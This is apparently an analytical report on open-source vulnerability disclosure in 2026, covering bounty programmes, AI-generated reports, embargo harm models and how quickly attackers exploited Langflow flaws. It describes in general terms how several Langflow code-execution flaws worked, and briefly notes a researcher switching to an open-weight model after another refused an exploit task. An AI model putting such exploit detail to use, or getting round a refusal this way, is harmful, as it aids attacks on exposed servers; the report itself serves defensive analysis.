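The Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, never had an agreement with huntr. Huntr offered bounties for flaws in some Apache projects anyway, and the foundation's security team occasionally looked at the reports as a courtesy.

The Apache Software Foundation has since stopped using huntr. According to its *huntr.com discontinued*, "the volume exploded and the quality imploded", perhaps because other bounty programmes had closed or because AI tools had spread. Most reports to the foundation now involve AI, but those from huntr seemed especially careless. Huntr also offered no good way for the team handling the reports to manage them with its own software. The foundation told huntr of its decision and received no answer.

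The foundation still accepts the same findings through its own channel, without a bounty. It asks finders to check them first against the project's security model, a document that describes what the software is meant to protect against. This can help finders catch mistaken reports before a volunteer has to read them.

### curl: from bad reports to too many good ones

curl is a program and library for transferring data over networks. It is not an AI tool, but its maintainers publish unusually detailed accounts of the reports they receive. In the first half of 2026, its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *The pressure* that the project was getting more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024.

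curl had paid bounties since April 2019. The programme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid finders more than $100,000. For years, over 15% of submissions turned out to be real vulnerabilities, but from 2025 the share fell below 5%. Stenberg blamed AI-written junk, a decline in the other reports, and finders who argued for the worst possible reading of a flaw but rarely helped to fix it. The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026.

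The number of reports fell sharply at first. From March, reports became better and more numerous, as Stenberg described in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). By April, about 16% were again turning out to be vulnerabilities. Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF told Infosecurity Magazine that open-source projects in general saw the same shift that spring, and he linked it to the release of stronger AI models to selected users.

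Better reports did not reduce the workload of curl's maintainers. At one report a day and a confirmation rate of 16%, curl would have roughly one real vulnerability a week, compared with about one every six weeks at 2025 rates. Each needs a fix, a check of which versions it affects and a written advisory. Reports that were not vulnerabilities would also have risen, from about three a week to about six. Many of those were still useful, since about 43% of the reports in 2026 described an ordinary bug.

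Reports produced entirely by AI can have a different mix. Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that an AI scanner reported 45 findings in curl, of which the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and only one was completely wrong.

In July 2026, curl accepted no vulnerability reports so that its maintainers could rest. curl is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), meaning it assigns CVE numbers to its own flaws, and someone told the project that the CVE rules require an answer within 72 hours for some critical flaws. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, replied that a Root, an organization that oversees CNAs, could assign a number in an emergency. No emergency number was needed, and in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. But the reports soon resumed,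 and the October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including curl's first of high severity since 2023.

Since 26 October, curl has asked finders to report low- and medium-severity flaws as public GitHub issues and to keep only more serious ones private. Over 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity, so nearly all reports are now public from the start. The maintainers hope that outsiders will help assess the reports and check the fixes. CVE records still appear only with the fixed release, which may come several weeks later. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit flaws and sees no way to avoid it.

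curl could not just ignore minor flaws, because a finder can appeal to the CVE Program. One finder appealed in February 2026 over a bug that curl had already fixed and considered too unlikely to matter. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times, received much the same answer each time, and agreed with curl on 24 June.

### How typical curl is

*Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects, including some agent frameworks. Two AI models classified the reports, and people decided the cases where the models disagreed. The share of reports with visible AI involvement rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Of the AI-involved reports that maintainers decided on, the share accepted grew by almost five percentage points per quarter.

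Reports were more likely to be valid if AI had helped to reproduce or diagnose the bug, but not if it had helped with the writing. Maintainers still rejected 23.5% of the AI-generated bug demonstrations they evaluated, compared with 5.1% of the others.

These were mostly ordinary bugs in public trackers, so the study offers little evidence about private security reports like those on huntr. It does support curl's account of improving quality, and it suggests that a good report needs verified claims and a bug that others can reproduce. The researchers checked for both before submitting 53 reports of their own on bugs that AI had found. Maintainers accepted 37, rejected two and had not yet decided on the rest.

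### The end of huntr's open-source programme

Huntr stopped taking reports on open-source software on 30 June 2026 and locked the existing ones on 31 July. Its staff promised to process as many as they could in between. Huntr said that any left over would stay private and their finders would receive no bounty. Maintainers and finders kept access to their old reports until 30 August, with no guarantee after October.

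Under the 90-day rule, any report submitted after 2 May would have reached its publication date after the lock. If the staff had not finished with it by then, the deadline no longer applied. The maintainers may know about such a flaw, because huntr invited them to review it. Downstream users know about it only if the maintainers announced it or the finder disclosed it elsewhere. Huntr's notice does not give the number of reports affected.

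Huntr said it wanted to spare maintainers the work of assessing reports. It now runs competitions in which people attack AI agents it has set up for the purpose. Software detects successful attacks, which avoids the delays, duplicates and arguments over severity that Huntr's *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI* blames on traditional bounties. But people attacking these agents won't find the missing check in Pelmet's calculator.

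Commercial interest may also have contributed. Palo Alto Networks, which acquired huntr in July 2025, sells a product that checks AI models for hidden threats. The company's *Reporting New Threats* credits huntr's community with supplying the product's intelligence. Huntr's separate bounty for flaws in model file formats, which is closely related to that product, remained open.

Huntr advised maintainers to move to GitHub Security Advisories. Between January and March 2026, GitHub had already received four times as many reports as in the previous 90 days, from more than twice as many people, according to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026). Huntr had not yet closed, so finders displaced by the closure did not cause the increase. The curl project had tried GitHub's form in February and given it up after a month, partly because GitHub emailed the full text of secret reports and the team could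 not discuss a report without the finder seeing it.

It isn't clear where huntr's finders went. Those who wanted money had fewer choices, because other bounties were ending too. Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs, lost its bounties when the donation-funded programme that paid them paused (Node.js, *Discontinuing security bug bounties*). TYPO3, a system for managing websites, ended its bounties after using up the year's budget (TYPO3, 2026). Finders who mainly wanted a CVE number could go to VulDB, despite its long queue. For a flaw in a small AI library, that would mean moving from huntr's 90-day wait before publication to a publisher with no minimum wait.

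### Should finders be paid?

Bounties lead people to examine code that nobody would otherwise check. curl paid an average of about $1,150 for each confirmed vulnerability, far less than a professional audit would probably cost per flaw. On huntr, an outside company provided the money, so even a project like Pelmet could have its code checked. Huntr's staff also assessed reports that maintainers ignored, and its deadline meant users would eventually learn of a serious flaw.

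The case against bounties is that they leave maintainers with unpaid work. Ayala, Tung and Garcia checked 1,000 bounty reports by hand and found that, for a flaw with a CVE number, the finder received an average of $56.67 and whoever fixed it received $4.95. Maintainers received nothing for showing that a report was wrong. CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source infrastructure projects, says in *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) that a low-impact report can take hours or days to evaluate. If each report takes only two hours and 5% are genuine, a maintainer spends 40 hours evaluating reports for every real flaw, before starting on the fix.

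Bad reports can also drive away good researchers. One researcher with a decade of contributions told Help Net Security that he did not expect to continue with certain programmes because they could not tell him apart from people with no credibility (*AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, 2026).

Money alone doesn't explain the surge in reports. According to HackerOne's figures, other open-source programmes that paid, including Ruby, Node.js and Rails, had no meaningful increase in reports in the year before curl ended its bounty. Curl's reports also reached record levels after it stopped paying. Better AI models arrived at about the same time, so bounties may still have an effect, but a project can't count on ending one to reduce its workload.

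Who checks a report first probably matters more. Huntr sent each report to the maintainers first, and its staff took over only if the maintainers didn't reply. A platform could instead try to reproduce every reported flaw before contacting the project, and pay properly for the fix. Pelmet's volunteers would then spend their evenings on real flaws, and the platform would deal with the false reports. Huntr's owners have chosen to pay for competitions instead.

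## What models of disclosure timing predict

Publishers differ widely in how long they wait before making a flaw public. Huntr normally waited 90 days, the curl project now wants minor flaws reported in the open, and VulDB sets no minimum. Publication lets users defend themselves and pressures maintainers, but it also informs attackers. Simple models can show when a longer wait helps or hurts downstream users.

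### Harm in three phases

After someone discovers a flaw, it can pass through three phases: secret, public without a fix, and fixed but not yet installed everywhere. The expected harm is the sum over the phases:

Harm = (T₁ × r₁ × N₁) + (T₂ × r₂ × N₂) + (T₃ × r₃ × N₃)

T is the length of a phase in days, r is the number of successful attacks per day per 1,000 exposed installations, and N is the average number of exposed installations, in thousands. A longer embargo lengthens the first phase and shortens the second, or removes the second if the fix is ready in time.

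Suppose Pelmet has 1,000 installations (all numbers here are invented). Once the calculator flaw is public, attackers succeed twice a day per 1,000 exposed installations. When the notice appears without a fix, 200 operators switch the calculator off, which leaves 800 installations exposed. After the fix comes out, upgrading takes 60 days, during which an average of 400 installations are exposed. The third phase therefore always includes 60 × 2 × 0.4 = 48 successful attacks.

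In the first example, attackers almost certainly don't know about the flaw, and the volunteers need 60 days to fix it whatever the deadline. In the second, a criminal is already using the flaw, and the volunteers' pace depends on the deadline. They finish on day 40 if the finder publishes on day 30, but on day 90 if the deadline is 90 days.

| Example | Deadline | Secret | Public without a fix | Fixed, not installed | Total |
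|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers don't know | 30 days | 30 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.3 | 30 × 2 × 0.8 = 48 | 48 | 96.3 |
| Attackers don't know | 90 days | 60 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.6 | 0 | 48 | 48.6 |
| A criminal knows | 30 days | 30 × 1 × 1 = 30 | 10 × 2 × 0.8 = 16 | 48 | 94 |
| A criminal knows | 90 days | 90 × 1 × 1 = 90 | 0 | 48 | 138 |

The longer embargo halves the harm in the first example and raises it by almost half in the second. With these numbers, neither change alone would reverse the result. If a criminal knew the flaw but the fix still took 60 days, there would be 108 attacks under the longer embargo and 126 under the shorter one. If the volunteers worked to the deadline but no criminal knew the flaw, there would be 48.9 attacks under the longer embargo and 64.3 under the shorter one.

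The formula covers only one flaw in one product. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* argues that publishing a vulnerability also promotes better design, and Dong and colleagues' variant searches showed that an advisory for one AI tool can expose the same mistake in another. Both are reasons to publish eventually, but these benefits don't depend much on whether publication comes on day 30 or day 90.

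### Whether deadlines produce fixes

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models the maintainer's response as a vendor's choice of when to release a fix. Working faster costs the vendor more, but waiting exposes customers to attacks, and the vendor bears only part of their losses. It therefore tends to release the fix later than would be best for society as a whole.

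A coordinator such as CERT/CC can push the vendor to fix a flaw sooner by setting a date on which it will publish the flaw. Attacks increase after that date, and so does the vendor's share of the losses, so an earlier fix becomes worth paying for. The coordinator should shorten the secret period until the harm from publishing earlier outweighs the benefit of a faster fix. The best date depends on the size of that harm and benefit, and sometimes the vendor releases the fix exactly on that date.

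The economists also considered users who can protect themselves without a fix, like the 200 operators who switched off Pelmet's calculator. When there are such users, the coordinator has more reason to publish early, which can increase the total harm because the other users are exposed to the attacks that follow.

There is evidence that publication speeds up fixes. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if disclosure raised a vendor's chance of finishing a patch each day from 1% to 2.5%, the median wait would fall from 69 days to 27. The data come from the early 2000s, so they are weak evidence about today's volunteer projects.

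More recent figures are consistent with a deadline effect. In a sample of 1,417 Zero Day Initiative advisories, Lbath and colleagues found that the median fixed case took between 96 and 119 days each year from 2016 to 2026, just inside the 120-day limit. Many vendors may be working to the deadline, but the sample has no cases without a deadline for comparison.

The economic model applies only if the maintainer loses something when users are attacked and can speed up the work by spending more. Pelmet's volunteers have no customers to lose and no budget for extra staff. They may care about their reputation, but they can work only as fast as their spare evenings allow. If a deadline can't make them faster, the first example applies, and publishing on day 30 doubles the harm. About half of the AI flaws on huntr's public pages had no fix, despite huntr's 90-day rule.

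Small teams can also struggle to decide on a fix. PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, had a flaw whose history went back to a 2024 security audit. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports the PHP Foundation's explanation that every possible fix risked breaking something and that few developers knew that part of the code well enough. At the time, no one knew how to use the flaw to run code, and work on it stalled and restarted over months.

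### Counting the possible orders

Householder and Spring (2021) of CERT/CC asked how often the events around a flaw's disclosure happen in a good order. *A State-Based Model for Multi-Party Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* uses six events: the maintainer learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, users install it, the public learns of the flaw, exploit code becomes public, and attacks begin.

The model covers six events: the maintainer learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, the fix is installed, the public learns of the flaw, exploit code is published, and attacks begin. Six events can occur in 720 orders, but the maintainer must know of the flaw before a fix is ready, and the fix must be ready before it is installed, which leaves 120. The model also assumes that a maintainer who doesn't yet know of the flaw learns of it as soon as the public does, and that publishing exploit code immediately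 makes the flaw public. These assumptions reduce the number of orders to 70. In 18 of them, the fix is ready before the flaw becomes public, before exploit code is published and before attacks begin.

The model then estimates how often events would happen in a good order by chance, assuming that every event that could come next is equally likely. For a fix to precede publication, the maintainer must first learn of the flaw before the public does and before exploit code appears, which has a one-in-three chance. The fix must then also come before public knowledge and exploit code, again with a one-in-three chance. By chance alone, the fix would therefore come first in one case out of nine, or about 11%.

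Householder and Spring measure skill as the observed share minus the share due to luck, divided by the largest possible improvement over luck. In Hasan and colleagues' data on Java packages, the fixed version came out before the NVD record in 82% of cases. Luck accounts for 11%, so the skill score is (0.82 − 0.11) ÷ 0.89 = 0.80. If earlier public bug reports and code changes count as publication, the share falls to 46% and the score to 0.39.

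The model's assumptions fit small projects poorly. Kamailio's maintainers learned of their VulDB records only when someone mentioned them on a mailing list, so publication doesn't always inform a maintainer at once. The model also treats installation as a single event, although Pelmet's thousand operators would upgrade on different days. Calculating the score also requires dates that are often missing from public records.

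### The chance that someone else finds it

An embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. Lbath and colleagues point out that the usual 90-day embargo is based on the assumption that others are unlikely to find the flaw before it is fixed, because discovery is rare. They cite a 2017 estimate by Ablon and Bogart of the research organisation RAND that about 5.7% of privately held, unpublished flaws are rediscovered each year.

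If the chance is the same every day, the flaw survives a year undiscovered with a probability of 0.943, and 90 days with a probability of 0.943 raised to the power 90/365. The chance of rediscovery during the embargo is therefore:

1 − 0.943^(90/365) = 0.014, or about 1.4%

At 50% a year, the same calculation gives 1 − 0.5^(90/365) = 0.157, or about 16%.

In the harm formula, rediscovery affects r₁, the attack rate during the secret phase. Suppose Pelmet's volunteers work to the deadline, and no criminal knows the flaw at first but one may find it later. Extending the deadline from 30 to 90 days then avoids the 16 attacks in the public phase but adds 60 days in which a criminal might be using the flaw secretly. The table assumes that every new finder is a criminal who succeeds once a day.

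| Chance of rediscovery | Chance within 90 days | Extra secret attacks with the longer deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year | 1.4% | 0.6 |
| 50% a year | 16% | 6 |
| 10% a week | 74% | 35 |

The longer deadline is better in the first two rows and worse in the third. But if only one in five new finders were a criminal, the 35 attacks would fall to about 10 and the longer deadline would be better again. A researcher who finds the same flaw and reports it does no harm, so a count of duplicate reports overstates the danger unless criminals are searching just as hard.

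RAND's estimate probably understates how often flaws in AI tools are rediscovered. It covers flaws that people had kept for their own use, which may be unusually hard to find. Many flaws in agent libraries are simple, such as a console without a login, and several groups of researchers now run similar tools on the same popular projects.

### When duplicates arrive within days

Jeremy Stanley coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, posted to the oss-security mailing list in April 2026, Stanley (2026) was tempted to assume that others could trivially find any flaw found with a language model, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. The projects already limited embargoes to 90 days, but Stanley wrote that their processes were "bursting at the seams".

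Other maintainers had similar experiences. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, wrote (as greg k-h, 2026) that different groups were reporting the same kernel bugs within the few days it took to merge a fix. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Coopersmith (2026) added links suggesting that maintainers of three DNS servers, which look up internet addresses, shared Stanley's doubts.

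Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed a rule in May that any security bug found by AI should be treated as public. He argued that a bug anyone can find with ordinary AI tools is not secret, and that handling it privately only makes it harder to fix. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, agreed almost entirely and cited up to three reports of the same issue within two days. He wanted an exception for finders who had done unusual work with the tool, but could not think how to word it because most reporters believe their own work is exceptional.

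The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* documentation tells people to treat a bug as public if they used AI to find it. They must not publish a reproducer (the code or steps that trigger the bug), but should say they have one and let maintainers ask for it privately. Withholding the reproducer keeps the most useful part of a report from attackers, although a capable AI agent may be able to rebuild it from the description.

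If a bug is not public, the kernel developers prefer to release a fix as soon as it exists, but can embargo it for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases. The embargo starts only after they have developed a fix, so it isn't comparable with huntr's 90 days, which started with the report.

Someone else in the *Documentation* discussion objected that Torvalds's reasoning applied too broadly. Anyone can look for bugs in open-source code, with or without AI, so every such bug is public in theory, but the objector did not think that justified disclosing them all immediately.

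The duplicate reports are good evidence that rediscovery is now common in the kernel, which attracts many researchers. Nobody has measured the rate for small agent libraries. A little-used project like Pelmet might receive no duplicates for months, while a popular one could receive several for a single flaw in a week.

### When a small clue is enough

Attackers may not need to find a flaw themselves if they can see a hint of it. Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, described such a case in August 2026. According to Willison (2026), Madhavapeddy's website received probes for a path traversal flaw about ten minutes after developers had shared a patch for discussion. Such probes had normally taken a few days to appear, which made it reasonable to release the fix within a week or two.

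The timing alone is weak evidence, because automated scanners routinely probe websites for path traversal. Madhavapeddy's experiment is more convincing. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his account of how his agents found the exploit when he told them only roughly what the flaw was about. One model refused the task, so he switched to the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, as an attacker could have done.

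Madhavapeddy concluded that open-source projects will have to change how they respond to security problems. He called for faster patching and releases, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

In the harm formula, a public hint ends the secret phase early. Pelmet's volunteers might think they were still under embargo while they discussed a code change on a public page, but an agent watching that page could already have worked out the flaw. Private discussion, for example in GitHub Security Advisories, would remove this clue. Madhavapeddy's case is therefore a strong argument against silent fixes that sit in public code for weeks, but a weaker one against embargoes that leave no public trace.

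An open-source project cannot hide its final patch. Schneier (2026) expects attackers to have working exploits as soon as an update is published, because AI is good at deriving them from patches. That would raise the attack rate in the third phase under every disclosure policy and make slow upgrades more dangerous.

More reports can also lengthen the first phase. Willison writes that the maintainer of rclone, a file-copying tool, received about 20 security reports through GitHub in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026. About three-quarters contained something that needed attention. A fix that once took a week may now wait behind dozens of others, and someone else could rediscover any of those flaws in the meantime.

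### Three reports of one PHP flaw

Two flaws in PHP itself, together called PHP2Shell, were disclosed under an embargo. Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026) write in *PHP2Shell*, the security company Wiz's announcement, that the flaws could let a stranger take over a web server, whatever application it ran. According to a timeline reproduced by Willison (2026), Wiz found the first flaw on 19 August with the help of AI models and reported its findings on 24 August. The PHP team acknowledged the reports on 21 September and released patches on 21 October, 58 days after Wiz reported its findings.

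Lbath and colleagues cite this as a case in which three parties reported the same flaw within six weeks. The Hacker News likewise names Wiz, OpenAI and the security firm Calif as finders. But Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* that, according to the PHP Foundation, Calif found the flaws through an OpenAI programme, and OpenAI and Wiz later verified them. If that account is right, the three reports are weaker evidence of independent rediscovery than they seem.

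The embargo failed when details leaked a day before the patches came out and two days before the planned disclosure on 22 October. Chainguard, a software supplier, also shipped the fixes before the embargo lifted. Its chief executive said reports of exploits justified this, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, found those reports unconvincing. Some operators took their websites offline as a precaution, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026).

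Lbath and colleagues also mention attempted attacks before the embargo ended. The leak could have prompted those attempts, so they don't prove that criminals had found the flaw themselves.

Even so, users had a patch about a day after the leak, and Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that a wave of mass website hacks was largely averted. If Wiz had published on 24 August, attackers would have had the details for more than three weeks before websites had a patch, even if publication had made the PHP team two and a half times as fast.

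Every additional finder, supplier or distributor who knows about an unpublished flaw could leak it. If 20 organisations each had an independent 2% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) expects many more multi-party disclosures as finders using AI examine the same widely used code.

Leaks can also be deliberate. In November 2026, a security company published a blog post about a serious flaw about six hours before the vendor released a patch. In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit* (2026), Space Rogue, whose employer had prepared protections under the same embargo, accused such companies of putting publicity ahead of users.

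### Who pays for immediate publication

The main reply to the case against embargoes is that immediate publication leaves users who upgrade slowly worse off. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) tells maintainers to keep the details of a flaw private until a fixed version exists, because publication reveals them to every attacker at once. This is a much greater danger than a few people finding the flaw independently.

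In the first Pelmet example, the 200 operators who switched off the calculator lost almost nothing under either deadline. The other 800 suffered all 48 attacks in the public phase. Some of them may never have read the notice, and others could not do without the calculator. They would also be slow to install the fix, so early publication exposes them to danger before the fix is released, in addition to the danger they already face between its release and its installation. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which patches for software on companies' computers could take more than six months to reach 90% of machines.

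This reply is weaker if criminals are already attacking. In the second example, even operators who ignored the notice did better with the 30-day deadline, because they got a fix 50 days sooner. But that result depends on publication making the volunteers work faster.

Frequent rediscovery is a stronger reason to shorten embargoes than to abolish them. If a flaw has a 10% chance of being rediscovered each week, the chance is 74% over 90 days but only 19% over 14 days. Pelmet's volunteers probably couldn't write and test a fix in two weeks of evenings. But a finder who used AI to discover the flaw could also use it to draft a patch, as one participant in Stanley's discussion suggested for anyone who goes public. If the student sent a tested patch with her first message, the volunteers would mainly have to review it, so the embargo could be short without exposing users to a public flaw that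 has no fix.

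## How soon attackers used published flaws in AI tools

The harm formula in the previous section depends heavily on how often attackers strike once a flaw is public. For Pelmet, that rate was invented and constant. Recorded attacks have been much less regular. Two flaws in Langflow, an AI tool, became public about two months apart. Attackers used one within days, but the other had no recorded attacks for more than seven months.

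### Two flaws in Langflow

Langflow users can write their own components in Python, and the program can check the code for mistakes. In CVE-2026-0768, this check ran any code it received, even from people who had not logged in, as Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys* explains. The Zero Day Initiative reported the flaw to the project's GitHub account on 18 July 2025, then asked about progress in September and for a fix in October. In December it announced that it would publish, and it did so on 9 January 2026, 175 days after the report and well past its usual limit of 120. Its advisory, *(0Day) Langflow code Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), names the vulnerable function and the field that carries the code, but contains no example of an attack. The only protection it recommends is restricting access to Langflow.

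CVE-2026-33017 affects workflows that owners share through a public link, for example to let visitors use a chatbot without an account. A visitor could send the server a replacement workflow containing Python code, and the server would run it. Aviral Srivastava writes on HackerNoon that he found the flaw by studying the fix for CVE-2025-3248, an older flaw in the code check. The maintainers had fixed the older flaw by requiring a login. Requiring one here would have made public links useless, so the server had to ignore the visitor's version and use the stored workflow.

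Srivastava reported the flaw privately through GitHub on 25 February 2026 and sent a couple of reminders. On 10 March, the maintainers replied and added a fix to the public source code. They then closed the advisory without publishing it but reopened it after Srivastava explained that users would get no automatic alerts without a public record.

| Event | CVE-2026-0768 | CVE-2026-33017 |
|---|---|---|
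| Private report | 18 July 2025 | 25 February 2026 |
| Fix in the public source code | Date unconfirmed | 10 March 2026 |
| First public advisory | 9 January 2026 | 16 March 2026 |
| Entry in GitHub's advisory database | 23 January 2026 | 17 March 2026, 20:05 UTC |
| CVE record | 23 January 2026 | 20 March 2026 |
| First recorded attack | 29 August 2026 | 18 March 2026, 16:04 UTC |
| KEV catalogue | Not listed by 1 September 2026 | 25 March 2026 |
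| First fixed release | Probably 1.10.1, before 25 August 2026 | 1.9.0, on 14 April 2026 |

The August date comes from an exploitation notice attached to the CVE record that GCVE (2026) reproduces. The next day, VulnCheck recorded more than 50 attacks on its decoys within a few hours, and it had recorded 360 by 31 August, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit Critical Langflow and Rails Flaws in Credential-Probing and C2 Activity* (2026). The attackers looked for passwords and for keys to cloud and AI services.

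### Which versions were safe

Sources disagree about which version fixed CVE-2026-33017. OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), a copy of the advisory, gives 1.8.1 as the last affected version and lists no fixed version. Langflow's release notes for 1.8.2 mentioned a fix, and at the time the NVD and GitHub's database showed that version as safe.

In *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, Engelberg and Ouzan (2026) tested that claim for the software company JFrog. They could not find the fix in the code of version 1.8.2, so they ran the public proof of concept against two distributions of that version, and the attack worked on both. The maintainers confirmed that 1.9.0 would be the first fixed version and corrected the range of affected versions in GitHub's database.

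When Engelberg and Ouzan published their results on 26 March, Langflow 1.9.0 was available only as a test build. The finished version came out on 14 April, according to CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026), a report on another Langflow flaw. The Hacker News reported that CISA had given federal agencies until 8 April to apply the fix. That was six days before the finished version came out, so agencies had to install a test build or take their servers offline.

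Srivastava and the maintainers had followed the usual order of coordinated disclosure, but the fix was only in the source code when the advisory came out, so it was a zero-day advisory for anyone who installed finished releases. Even an operator who upgraded on the first possible day was exposed for about four weeks. Delaying the advisory until 14 April would have left the fix in public code for 35 days with no warning to users. The maintainers could have avoided both problems by including the fix in 1.8.2.

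Nobody has confirmed a fix for CVE-2026-0768. In early September, Holm Security found no Langflow advisory that named it, and Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting langflow package, versions [0,]* (2026) lists every version as affected. The most likely fix is version 1.10.1, judging by what the maintainers changed for a closely related flaw, CVE-2026-0770. Both flaws are in the code check, and the Zero Day Initiative reported and published them on the same days, as its *(0Day) Langflow exec_globals Inclusion of Functionality from Untrusted Control Sphere* (2026) shows.

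Resecurity's *Exploiting Langflow's validate_code() Endpoint for Remote Code Execution* explains that Python calculates a function's default values when it defines the function, so code hidden there ran during the check even if nobody called the function. In Langflow 1.10.1, the check confirms that the text is valid Python without running it. That should also stop attacks through CVE-2026-0768, whose advisory describes the same check running submitted text.

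The evidence about version 1.10.1 is somewhat inconsistent. AhnLab's *Langflow Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-0770)* says that no patch existed on 27 July, but its *Langflow OSS Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-7873)*, which covers another code injection flaw in the same check, tells users to install 1.10.1. Langflow was at version 1.11.5 by 25 August, so 1.10.1 was out before the first recorded attack on CVE-2026-0768. Users who had upgraded for other reasons were probably safe by then, although no advisory had told them so.

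Users who relied on a scanner may have had no warning. The CVE record for CVE-2026-0768 lists only version 1.4.2 as affected, although SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* includes all earlier releases. GitHub's entry, which GCVE's *GHSA-X5PR-RVJJ-J6QM* (2026) reproduces, names no package. A scanner that used either record would not have flagged version 1.5.

Holm Security recommends Langflow 1.12.0 or later, which adds an optional sandbox. That advice is out of date because version 1.13.0 fixed two more critical flaws in November, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026).

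### How fast the fast case was

The attack on CVE-2026-33017 was fast by any of three measures, and the often-repeated figure of 20 hours is the shortest. That figure comes from the cloud security company Sysdig, whose *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) counts from the flaw's appearance in GitHub's advisory database at 20:05 UTC on 17 March. Srivastava dates the project's own advisory to 16 March, which would make the delay between 40 and 64 hours. Attackers could also have read the fix in the source code for eight days.

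The advisory contained a proof of concept, although Sysdig also stated that no public one existed and that attackers had built working exploits from the advisory's description. OSV's copy of the advisory, last modified 11 minutes after the entry appeared, includes a complete working request and explains how to prepare a server that still has its default settings. Sysdig's narrower statement, that GitHub had no separate repository with a proof of concept, may be correct. The case shows how quickly attackers can use a finished example, but provides little evidence of how quickly they can work from a description alone.

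It is also uncertain whether the first visitors were criminals. Within 35 minutes, four internet addresses sent the same harmless test to find out which user account the server was running under. Sysdig thinks a single operator used all four. Researchers looking for vulnerable servers send similar tests.

SC Media asked Sysdig about this possibility for its article *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours*. Sysdig was confident that the visitors were attackers because some had tried to download more malicious software. That evidence applies only to later visitors. Between 21 and 24 hours after the database entry, someone tried to install a second program, and at about 25 hours someone copied the server's stored keys. The first clearly hostile act therefore came at least an hour after the first recorded attack. The difference is trivial here, but in a slower case, counting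 a researcher's test as the "first exploitation" could date it weeks too early.

### What honeypots can and cannot show

Ordinary users have no reason to visit a honeypot, so nearly every request to one is suspicious. The operator can record when a request arrived, what it contained and what the visitor did next. VulnCheck runs real, vulnerable copies of Langflow for this purpose and calls them canaries.

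*Same Target, Different Playbooks*, by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, describes two break-ins to VulnCheck's canaries. The company set up one canary with Langflow 1.6.9 on 12 May 2026. Eight days later, an attacker got in through CVE-2026-5027, a path traversal flaw in file uploads. The attacker installed remote access tools and, on 30 May, ran a program that collected passwords and keys. According to The Stack, Langflow 1.9.0 had already fixed the flaw, so the attack depended on the canary running an older version.

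VulnCheck investigated the break-in on 8 June and listed the flaw as exploited in its catalogue the same day. That was 19 days after the attack, even though the company owned the machine. The delay could be much longer for attacks on other people's servers.

A honeypot records only the attacks that reach it. VulnCheck saw the first attacks on CVE-2026-0768 only on its canaries in the United Kingdom, so a company with honeypots only in other countries could have missed them. If an attacker tried 5% of all Langflow servers at random, a company with 20 honeypots would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one attempt (1 − 0.95^20), but a company with three would have only a 14% chance. Attacks aimed at particular organisations might never reach a honeypot.

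Honeypots can't show how many people suffered harm either. VulnCheck counted more than 15,000 successful attempts to exploit three Langflow flaws, all against its own honeypots. It could see only hundreds of vulnerable Langflow servers on the whole internet. SecurityWeek described the attempts as attacks "successfully exploiting Langflow instances", which readers could easily take to mean 15,000 victims.

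The number of source addresses is also a poor guide to the number of attackers. Sysdig recorded six addresses in 48 hours. Four sent the same test and the other two shared a server, so the traffic may have come from only two operators.

Security companies produce most of these reports and sell protection against the attacks they describe. Sysdig, for example, recommends detecting intruders by their behaviour and lists the rules in its own product that would have caught them. A company has little reason to publish a report about a flaw that nobody attacked, so fast and dramatic cases are probably overrepresented. The reports are still useful because many contain exact times and details that others can check. CrowdSec also states that its counts are attempts, that they come from a sample of machines, and that one operator may use many addresses.

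### A summer of old flaws

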